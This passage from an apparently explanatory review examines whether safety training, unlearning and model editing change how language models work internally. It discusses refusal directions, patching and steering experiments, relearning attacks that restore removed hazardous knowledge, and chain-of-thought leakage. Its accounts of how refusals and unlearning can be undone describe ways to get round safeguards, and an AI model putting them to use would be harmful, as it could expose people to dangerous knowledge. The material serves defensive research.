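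Instead they used the size of the drop to choose training examples. From about 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drop from the plateau to the final score.

| Training data | Harmful replies, R1-distilled Llama 8B | Harmful replies, R1-distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Full set | 2.5% | 1.0% |

These figures are for direct harmful requests. So few examples nearly matched the full set, which suggests that the training linked the models' answers to a signal they already had. That would make it a light fix of the kind Lambert describes, which draws out what is already there. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the heads that worked against refusal changed or something else now outweighs them.

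### Three training methods compared

Most of this research examines finished models, so it can't separate the effects of the training method from those of the data or the model's design. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) came closer to separating them by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning to the training replies, explaining why a request was safe or harmful. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

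The outputs already differed a good deal. In the table below, the disguised requests are 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, the mixed attacks are 420 StrongREJECT prompts, and the harmless requests are 250 XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmful replies, disguised requests | Harmful replies, mixed attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
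| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
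| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues then calculated a refusal direction for each trained model using Arditi's method. In all three model families, the directions from supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Qwen, the direction was strongest in layers 22 to 30 after supervised training or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

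To find the components responsible, the researchers patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones, using 256 pairs. They scored each patch as

E = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the gap between the model's scores for its likeliest refusal token and its likeliest compliance token. A value of 1 means that the patch made the model respond as it would to a harmless prompt, so the component had been supporting refusal. A negative value means that the component had been working against refusal.

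| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar effects in all tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Similar effects in all tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | Late MLPs support refusal | MLP in layer 31 works against refusal (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 supports refusal (+0.48) |

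The Qwen results are the most relevant to whether a fix can be judged by the model's answers. The model gave harmful replies to 36.6% of disguised requests when its training data included reasoning and 35.3% when it didn't, a difference within the margin of error. But the late MLPs supported refusal in one version, and the MLP with the largest effect opposed it in the other. A developer who relied on the harmful-reply rate would have missed this internal difference. Testing more kinds of output would have helped, because the two versions refused very different shares of harmless requests.

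Steering gave further signs that the trained models work differently. The researchers pushed activations towards refusal in one of two sets of layers. They associate the first set, where the refusal direction was largest, with recognising harm, and the second, where patching had most effect, with executing the refusal. In Gemma trained with reasoning, the strongest push cut harmful replies from 36.0% to 17.2% in the recognition layers and from 38.0% to 32.8% in the execution layers. The gap was smaller after supervised training. In Qwen trained with ORPO, steering in the execution layers worked at least as well as in the recognition layers. In Qwen trained with reasoning, the two sets of layers coincided and steering had little effect.

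Steering also damaged some models more than others. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed roughly level. In Qwen after supervised training, the strongest steering in the recognition layers cut harmful replies from 32.8% to 5.6% but also cut accuracy from 59.0% to 30.0%. Llama's accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% at half that strength. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Llama was no longer producing usable answers. Refusal and general ability seem hard to separate in that model, at least along this direction.

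Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes how a model computes a refusal. Their study is the best evidence for this so far, but it doesn't completely isolate the method. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so its training set was different, with 11,179 prompts compared with 20,000 for the others. The two supervised versions shared their prompts and objective but learned to write different text, so comparing them tests the effect of adding reasoning to the data.

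The timing of the decision may also explain some of the difference. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to reason rather than refuse. That is a real change in process, though less surprising than a new way of judging harm. Timing can't easily explain the result for Llama, which often refused direct requests without any written reasoning and still had a distinct refusal direction.

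The measurements are also somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. For Gemma after supervised training or ORPO, the ranking of components varied a lot with the choice of prompts, which would be expected if many components have similar effects.

The study left out reinforcement learning, which many developers use. To examine that stage in much larger models, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released models. The results were very similar on unsafe replies, unwarranted refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at a programming task. Most of Gemini's safety behaviour therefore seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though the team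 warns against assuming the same of other models. The team compared only behaviour, and the Qwen results show that models with similar scores can differ internally.

### What a localised refusal signal leaves open

The experiments on the refusal direction don't establish that safety training adds a switch and leaves the model's reasoning untouched. Many different computations could produce the same signal, and removing the signal would stop the refusal whichever computation produced it.

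Small changes in the weights don't prove that the process is unchanged either. In GPT-2, tiny shifts across the network added up to a large change in which neurons responded. Nguyen and colleagues found that all three methods moved the refusal direction away from the corresponding direction in the base model, so training had altered how the network represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. This is evidence against the idea that training only adds a refusal switch to an otherwise identical model, but it doesn't show that the new representation reflects better reasons.

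In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also treat accounts in which safety training changes outputs more than internal representations as hypotheses about particular models and interventions. They see no basis yet for a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment. The evidence for suppression is strongest where researchers brought the old behaviour back, as with toxic text and answers to harmful requests. The evidence is much weaker on whether training changed how a model judges harm, because switching refusal on or off doesn't test that judgement.

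## Unlearning: whether removed knowledge is gone

Refusal training leaves a model with the dangerous knowledge it acquired in pretraining, so a user who gets past the refusal can obtain that knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities, such as private details about a person, passages from copyrighted books, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. If the removal succeeds, neither a cleverly worded request nor further training on other material can bring the knowledge back.

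### Raising the loss and scrambling activations

Most methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted text, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general objective as

minimise ℓ_forget(θ) + γ · ℓ_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and γ sets how strongly the training protects other abilities. The methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_forget.

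One family of unlearning methods raises the loss on the unwanted text (the forget set). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and ordinary training lowers it. Gradient ascent reverses these updates, which makes the forget set less and less probable. Because the loss has no upper limit, the updates can keep damaging the model long after the forget set has become improbable. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also describe negative preference optimization (NPO), a version of DPO that uses rejected replies but no preferred ones and keeps the model closer to the original.

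The other family scrambles the activations that unwanted text evokes. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which uses

ℓ_forget = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

ℓ_retain = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here M(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, M₀(x) is the original model's activation at that layer, u is a random vector and c sets its size. The later layers receive something close to noise on hazardous text and the same input as before on other text.

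*K-Bench* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that some methods intervene while the model runs and don't change the weights. These methods may filter inputs or edit activations, but anything stored in the weights stays there.

### What complete removal would mean

Ideally, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the material to be forgotten. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing models with the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the rest of the training data. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data give different weights.

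*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal for single facts. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that went through the same process in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer. This definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

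### The relearning test

Nobody can compute how much unlearned information remains in a large network's weights, so researchers estimate it by training the model further. In Deeb and Roger's version, the developer first tries to remove a set of facts from the model, such as the years of several hundred historical events. The tester splits these facts at random into five parts, fine-tunes the unlearned model on four of them and asks it about the fifth. Because the unlearning covered all five parts, fine-tuning on four may lift a general block on such answers. If accuracy on the fifth part then rises, the fine-tuning data cannot have supplied those answers, so they were probably still in the weights.

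A tester who trained a model on the same facts they later asked about couldn't tell whether the model had recovered those facts or learned them anew. The training facts and test facts must also be independent. If the training facts included the date of a peace treaty, for instance, the model could use it to guess when the war ended.

Even with independent facts, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions teaches a model the format, and perhaps some tricks for guessing the answer. WMDP is a widely used benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The tester therefore needs to give the same fine-tuning to a model that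 never had the knowledge, and count only the difference in accuracy between the two models as recovery.

Deeb and Roger ran this check on randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing, so the facts were close to independent. In other settings, relearning can improve a model's performance even on information it never had. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), an image classifier trained from scratch without one of ten classes went from 0% accuracy on that class to between 19.6% and 89.4% under one relearning procedure. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports a similar problem in models of knowledge graphs, where facts are links between entities. Even the retrained model regained some of the missing links when the researchers fine-tuned it on the remaining ones.

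### How much came back

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B. They unlearned facts written as plain text, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, using 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their four datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained questions. Their measure was

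recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which guessing can't explain.

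The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. The recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. Recently taught facts may be easier to remove, so benchmarks built on them probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

A low recovery rate would not prove removal either because, as Deeb and Roger note, a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. They tried to create this situation by hiding some birthdays while preserving others. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, but Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this artificial case represents natural ones.

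Researchers still use the test in 2026, and some newer methods do better on it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that have forgotten equally much before retraining, so a method can't look robust just because it had forgotten more to begin with. Adding the paper's technique to existing methods reduced how much of the removed knowledge retraining brought back.

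Resistance to retraining can also mean that the model is broken. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP when retrained after RMU, and 30 points after a variant of it. Other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues describe the same dilemma for six methods, with either the knowledge staying recoverable or the model losing much else. They often recovered forgotten answers by changing only the prompt, so further training can't have taught the model those answers.

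### Sentence form and topic

Unlearned material can return after fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain it. The usual explanation was that the harmless text shared a topic with the unlearned material. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, supported this explanation. It fine-tuned unlearned models on text of high, medium and low relevance to the unlearned material, and the most relevant text led to the most recovery.

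Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that comparison. The sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, and BLUR measured it only at the end of the pass. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For material about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the characters. This experiment scored recovery by how much wording the answers shared with the original model's, so some of the apparent recovery may be a return to fluent writing rather than to the facts.

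Their main experiment avoids that problem. It used a Llama 2 model that had learned question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and unlearned ten of them. The test was whether the model could again produce the authors' full names, which a model without the data would have almost no chance of guessing exactly. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of authors the model was meant to remember. To compare two sentences a and b, the researchers used

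similarity(a, b) = 1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer sentence)

The name questions averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Training on the name questions consistently brought back more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors recovered nothing, while training on the names of different authors restored forgotten names within a few updates. It looks as if unlearning blocked answers to one form of question, and training on that form removed the block. Yoon and colleagues found that rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning reduced the recovery. But their model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, where Deeb and Roger found some unlearning methods unusually effective, so the relative importance of form and topic could differ for knowledge from pretraining.

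### Looking for the hidden knowledge

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks small enough to see what unlearning does to the weights. Each two-layer network learned to recognise whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The pattern of weights in the first layer shows which clauses the network has learned. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network only on the others, and counted how often its detection rate for the erased clause returned to at least 80%.

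| Method of erasure | Networks that recovered within 60 epochs | Median time to recover | Distance of clause weights from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 epochs | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 epochs | 0.004 |
| Distillation without the clause | 0% | None recovered | 1.013 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The distance here compares patterns in the neurons that detect clauses, and is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the old one, in this case without examples of the erased clause.

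Gradient ascent and task vectors barely moved the weights. Fine-tuning on other clauses then moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure, which random drift would be unlikely to do. Kodama and colleagues conclude that the clauses share features, so training on some restores the others.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026), a small network compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature while holding the compression step fixed. The network then scored 0.505 at detecting that feature, on the same scale as the chest X-ray study, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815.

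The fixed compression step guaranteed that the feature would survive inside the network, so recovering it in that experiment shows only how a network could hide it. When Samanta and colleagues let the compression step change as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's score on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes still found traces of the feature. Training on the same objective therefore either hid the feature or removed much of it, depending on which weights could change.

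There is related evidence from language models. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

A = h × ∂P(y|x) / ∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x. Genuine removal should weaken the neurons that had supported the answer. In 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, common unlearning methods mostly strengthened influences against it instead. When the researchers retrained the Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the others rose from zero to 68% after gradient ascent and 53% after RMU. Penalising the growth of opposing influences during unlearning kept it to 15%.

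Recovery after retraining on unrelated instructions was weaker, mostly at or below 33%. Yang, Kim and colleagues treat 33% as the accuracy of random guessing, so these lower figures are hard to interpret without a never-trained baseline.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

Most unlearning runs are short. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when training continues long after the model stops producing the unwanted output. They mainly used a 12.6-million-parameter transformer and an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

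Each sentence in the language has 16 tokens, generated through four levels of rules. At every level, a symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable pairs of symbols, much as one meaning can have several wordings. The researchers pretrained the model on the full language, then deleted half of the pairs and fine-tuned it on sentences that used only the rest. They didn't penalise the deleted pairs.

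At first, half of the choices in the model's own sentences came from the deleted rules, but that share soon fell to almost zero. To test whether the model could still interpret the deleted pairs, the researchers replaced one permitted pair in a sentence with a deleted pair of the same meaning and compared the activations. The similarity stayed close to 1, and the model still used deleted pairs correctly in context to predict what came next. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more training.

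The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly η, however large the gradient is. If all the updates point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and it moves about η√t. The time to travel a distance d is therefore

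t = d/η for a steady push

t = (d/η)² for random drift

The researchers tested three learning rates across a tenfold range. Suppression of the output followed the first formula, and decay of the representation followed the second. The output seems to change because the training data steadily push it, while the representation erodes through accumulated noise. Results from other changes to the training support this explanation.

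| Change to the fine-tuning | Suppression of the output | Decay of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times lower | About 10 times slower | About 100 times slower |
| Pull towards the original weights | Same speed | Slower, or none |
| Pull towards zero (weight decay) | Same speed | Faster if the pull is strong |
| No further push against tokens that are already improbable | Levels off at a small value | Same speed |

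Retraining on the full language showed how much knowledge remained. Models taken from the period between suppression and decay relearned rules above the lowest level faster than a new network could learn them. By the end of the longest fine-tuning, only the top-level rules were still relearned faster. These relearning times come from a single run. They also began to rise while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable and therefore took longer to reverse. Slow relearning can therefore result from strong suppression as well as from lost knowledge.

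A 34-million-parameter model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, showed a similar pattern. Within 100 steps it no longer wrote French well, but its ability to represent French sentences declined only after that. When retrained on both languages, the model from step 100 recovered French almost immediately, while models from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as one that had learned only English. Results were similar with Turkish in place of French. Two larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed this separation between output and representation only in some cases.

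*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, concludes that no existing method reliably achieves forgetting equivalent to retraining without the data. The relearning results are consistent with this for standard methods on large models. But further training may still be able to remove some knowledge. In the bilingual model, after long enough training, one language went from being suppressed to being nearly lost, judged against a model that had never learned it.

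This is not yet a practical method of unlearning. The drift is undirected, so it would presumably also erode useful abilities that the fine-tuning data don't exercise. A developer who protects those abilities by keeping the weights close to their original values may protect the suppressed knowledge too. Luo and colleagues studied supervised training on a narrower version of the original data, and their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning or to methods that target specific facts.

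### Answers withheld while the reasoning still contains them

A model that writes a chain of thought can reveal supposedly forgotten material before it answers. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models as removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the final answer.

Wang and colleagues applied RMU to reasoning models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. RMU appeared to work when judged by final answers on WMDP. They then had another model, o3-mini, sort the written reasoning into four categories: irrelevant content, relevant knowledge, correct elimination of wrong options, and support for the right answer. They count the last three as leaks, and found them in 19.7% of cases.

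That figure needs a baseline, because a model with ordinary biology knowledge could rule out a wrong option or mention a relevant fact without having seen the hazardous material, and the researchers would count this as a leak. The evidence that unlearning affected the answer more than the reasoning is much stronger when the reasoning supports the correct answer and the model then gives a wrong one. *CiPO* (2026) instead has a judge rate from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer.

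Forcing the model to skip its reasoning, or discouraging words such as "wait", did not reliably remove the sensitive content. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that also scrambles the model's activations on reasoning text about the forgotten topic. They added training on worked reasoning because two unlearning methods had harmed the models' performance in mathematics and science: RMU alone damaged it, and NPO reduced it to zero. Models trained with the new method leaked much less of the sensitive content, though the knowledge could still influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

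*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher leakage in the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its reasoning leaked the information to be forgotten in 78.5% of cases before unlearning and in 61% to 72% afterwards, depending on which of six methods was used. Accuracy on questions about the same material fell only from 52% to between 41% and 47%. Unlearning therefore seems to have been incomplete in both the answers and the reasoning, rather than in the reasoning alone.

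### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Developers can avoid the problem by never training on the material. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to check flagged documents from the final stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

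Models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions either, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in their prompt, such as search results. Post-training that disrupted the models' activations on such material helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering also can't correct a finished model, so a developer who later finds another dangerous subject has to pretrain again.

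*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing only the tokens about medicine from training data reduced a model's medical ability more than removing whole documents about medicine. The paper estimates how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's medical ability. For the largest models tested, it was about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

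In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with gradient ascent on medical text. To match a model trained on unfiltered data, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as one trained only on filtered data. That resistance may be useful in a model with public weights, but it goes beyond the ideal of exact unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material. Resistance to relearning is therefore not a direct measure of how much knowledge is absent.

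### Distilling into a fresh network

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests unusually directly whether models that give the same answers also produce them by the same process. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages. The two models ended up agreeing almost perfectly, so judged by outputs alone, the bilingual model had ideally unlearned Korean.

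When trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialised network that had imitated the English-only model equally well learned Korean at about the same rate as that model. Experiments on forgetting multiplication and division gave the same result. The two imitators differed in their starting weights, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from something in its old weights that no longer showed in its outputs.

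Distillation can turn suppression into removal. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new network on the suppressed model's outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it has no access to knowledge the teacher retains but suppresses. In some experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues, the students resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. It was weaker in arithmetic after the unlearning method RMU, which had left more of the unwanted ability visible and done more damage to other abilities.

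Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one partway:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size and α controls how much of the old network disappears. They then trained the damaged network to imitate the suppressed one. More damage made relearning harder but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models and cleanly separated abilities. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, where hazardous and useful knowledge are much harder to separate.

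## Edited facts: whether a patched model reasons from the patch

Model editing replaces a fact in a model with a different one, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the fact. A developer might use editing to make a model name the new head of a company without retraining the whole model. Edits are the clearest cases for studying targeted fixes, because much of what else should change follows logically from the new fact. For example, if the company has a new head, the model should also change its answer when a tester asks who the head's spouse is.

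### Changing one answer in the weights

Locate-and-edit methods look for the part of the network that most affects an answer and change only that part. The best known is ROME, or rank-one model editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a weight matrix W inside one MLP as a look-up table that takes in one vector (the key) and returns another (the value). For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the key k is the vector that reaches W at the last token of her name.

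ROME searches for a value v that would make the model continue with "English" instead of "French", then adds a matrix Δ to the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different network design, states the requirement as

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

The simplest matrix that meets it is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With this choice, the output for any other key k′ changes in proportion to k · k′, so keys orthogonal to k give the same output as before. ROME uses a refined version that accounts for which keys are common. No step of the procedure deals with the consequences of the new fact.

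### A company with a new head

Suppose Ana Ruiz, who is Spanish, used to run Tarnwick, an invented car maker. A developer edits a model so that it names Tom Keller, who is Dutch, as the company's current head. The model already has a good deal of information about both people.

| Question | Old answer | Correct new answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the head of Tarnwick? | Ana Ruiz | Tom Keller | The patched answer |
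| Who heads the company that makes the Corvid car? | Ana Ruiz | Tom Keller | The patched answer, once it has identified Tarnwick |
| Who is Tom Keller's employer? | Ostra Bank | Tarnwick | The new fact in reverse |
| What nationality is the head of Tarnwick? | Spanish | Dutch | Keller as a step towards another fact |
| Who is married to the head of Tarnwick? | Luis Vega | Eva Smit | Keller as a step towards another fact |

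*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measured how much accuracy differs between such questions. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, each with six paraphrases, and had them answer without written reasoning. When the answer was the newly taught name, as in the question about the Corvid, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. When they had to use that name to find another fact, such as the head's nationality or spouse, they were right about 30% of the time. In many of the errors, the model gave the new name itself, which would be like answering "Tom Keller" when asked who Tarnwick's head is married to.

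The edit fails on the employer question for another reason. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits. A model with only the first edit would probably still name Keller's old employer.

### Ripple effects and multi-step questions

Two benchmarks from 2023 made an edit's consequences a standard part of testing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, built from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Edits came with an average of roughly 19 to 27 questions each. Some tested logical consequences, such as the siblings of a newly added sibling, and others tested facts that should have stayed the same. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question,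 and only those questions about consequences that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

GPT-2 XL edited with ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each of two kinds of two-step question. Edited models scored 87% or more in every setting when the question only used another name for the same subject. Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures from each of three models after ROME edits. The models gave their old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they avoided answering or gave a wrong or unrelated answer, so the edit had often disturbed the related knowledge without updating it.

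Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQuAKE*. In their example, an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and the model must then say who is married to the prime minister. Questions had two to four steps, and the researchers kept only chains for which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could give every original fact when asked for it separately. They wrote each question in three ways and accepted a correct answer to any of them.

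| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions, direct answer | Multi-step questions, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original facts | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Written reasoning helps because the model can state the new name and then answer an ordinary question about it. On a second set, built from real changes in the world, the score for an older method called MEND rose from 16.0% to 38.2% with a chain of thought, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. The model could therefore use the edited fact more often when it reasoned in writing than when it did not.

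### Negated questions and other controls

Later work found that even the scores on direct questions were too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced much of the inflation to teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when checking each next one. Testers also cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. When an edited Llama 2 wrote its own answers to questions it had previously got wrong, its average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

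Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that edits succeed through shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes a classifier give the wrong label. Edits could similarly link a name to an answer without regard to the rest of the sentence. The researchers tested nine locate-and-edit methods with two simple controls, negation and a true-or-false question. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits from each dataset:

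| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New answer after "is", when the edit used "is not" | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

A model edited to treat English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", but most edited models made this kind of error on three of the datasets. This is unsurprising, because the edits change the activation at the name, and the model processes text from left to right, so that activation is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Any correction for "not" has to come later in the computation.

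Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, since the "is not" scores on Wiki-CounterFact were low. They also did not give the negated prompts to unedited models, which may complete such sentences badly too. Their other controls are more convincing. After an edit that used "is not English", the model still tended to answer "English", a word it would have had little reason to produce before the edit. For the true-or-false test, they left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit.

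An edited model can also revert to its old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a mention of the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", before the question. When they used a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama-3-8B reverted in 72.5% of cases after edits by AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. They had selected cases where the model reverted after editing by at least one of three other methods, so the figure does not estimate how often models revert in general.

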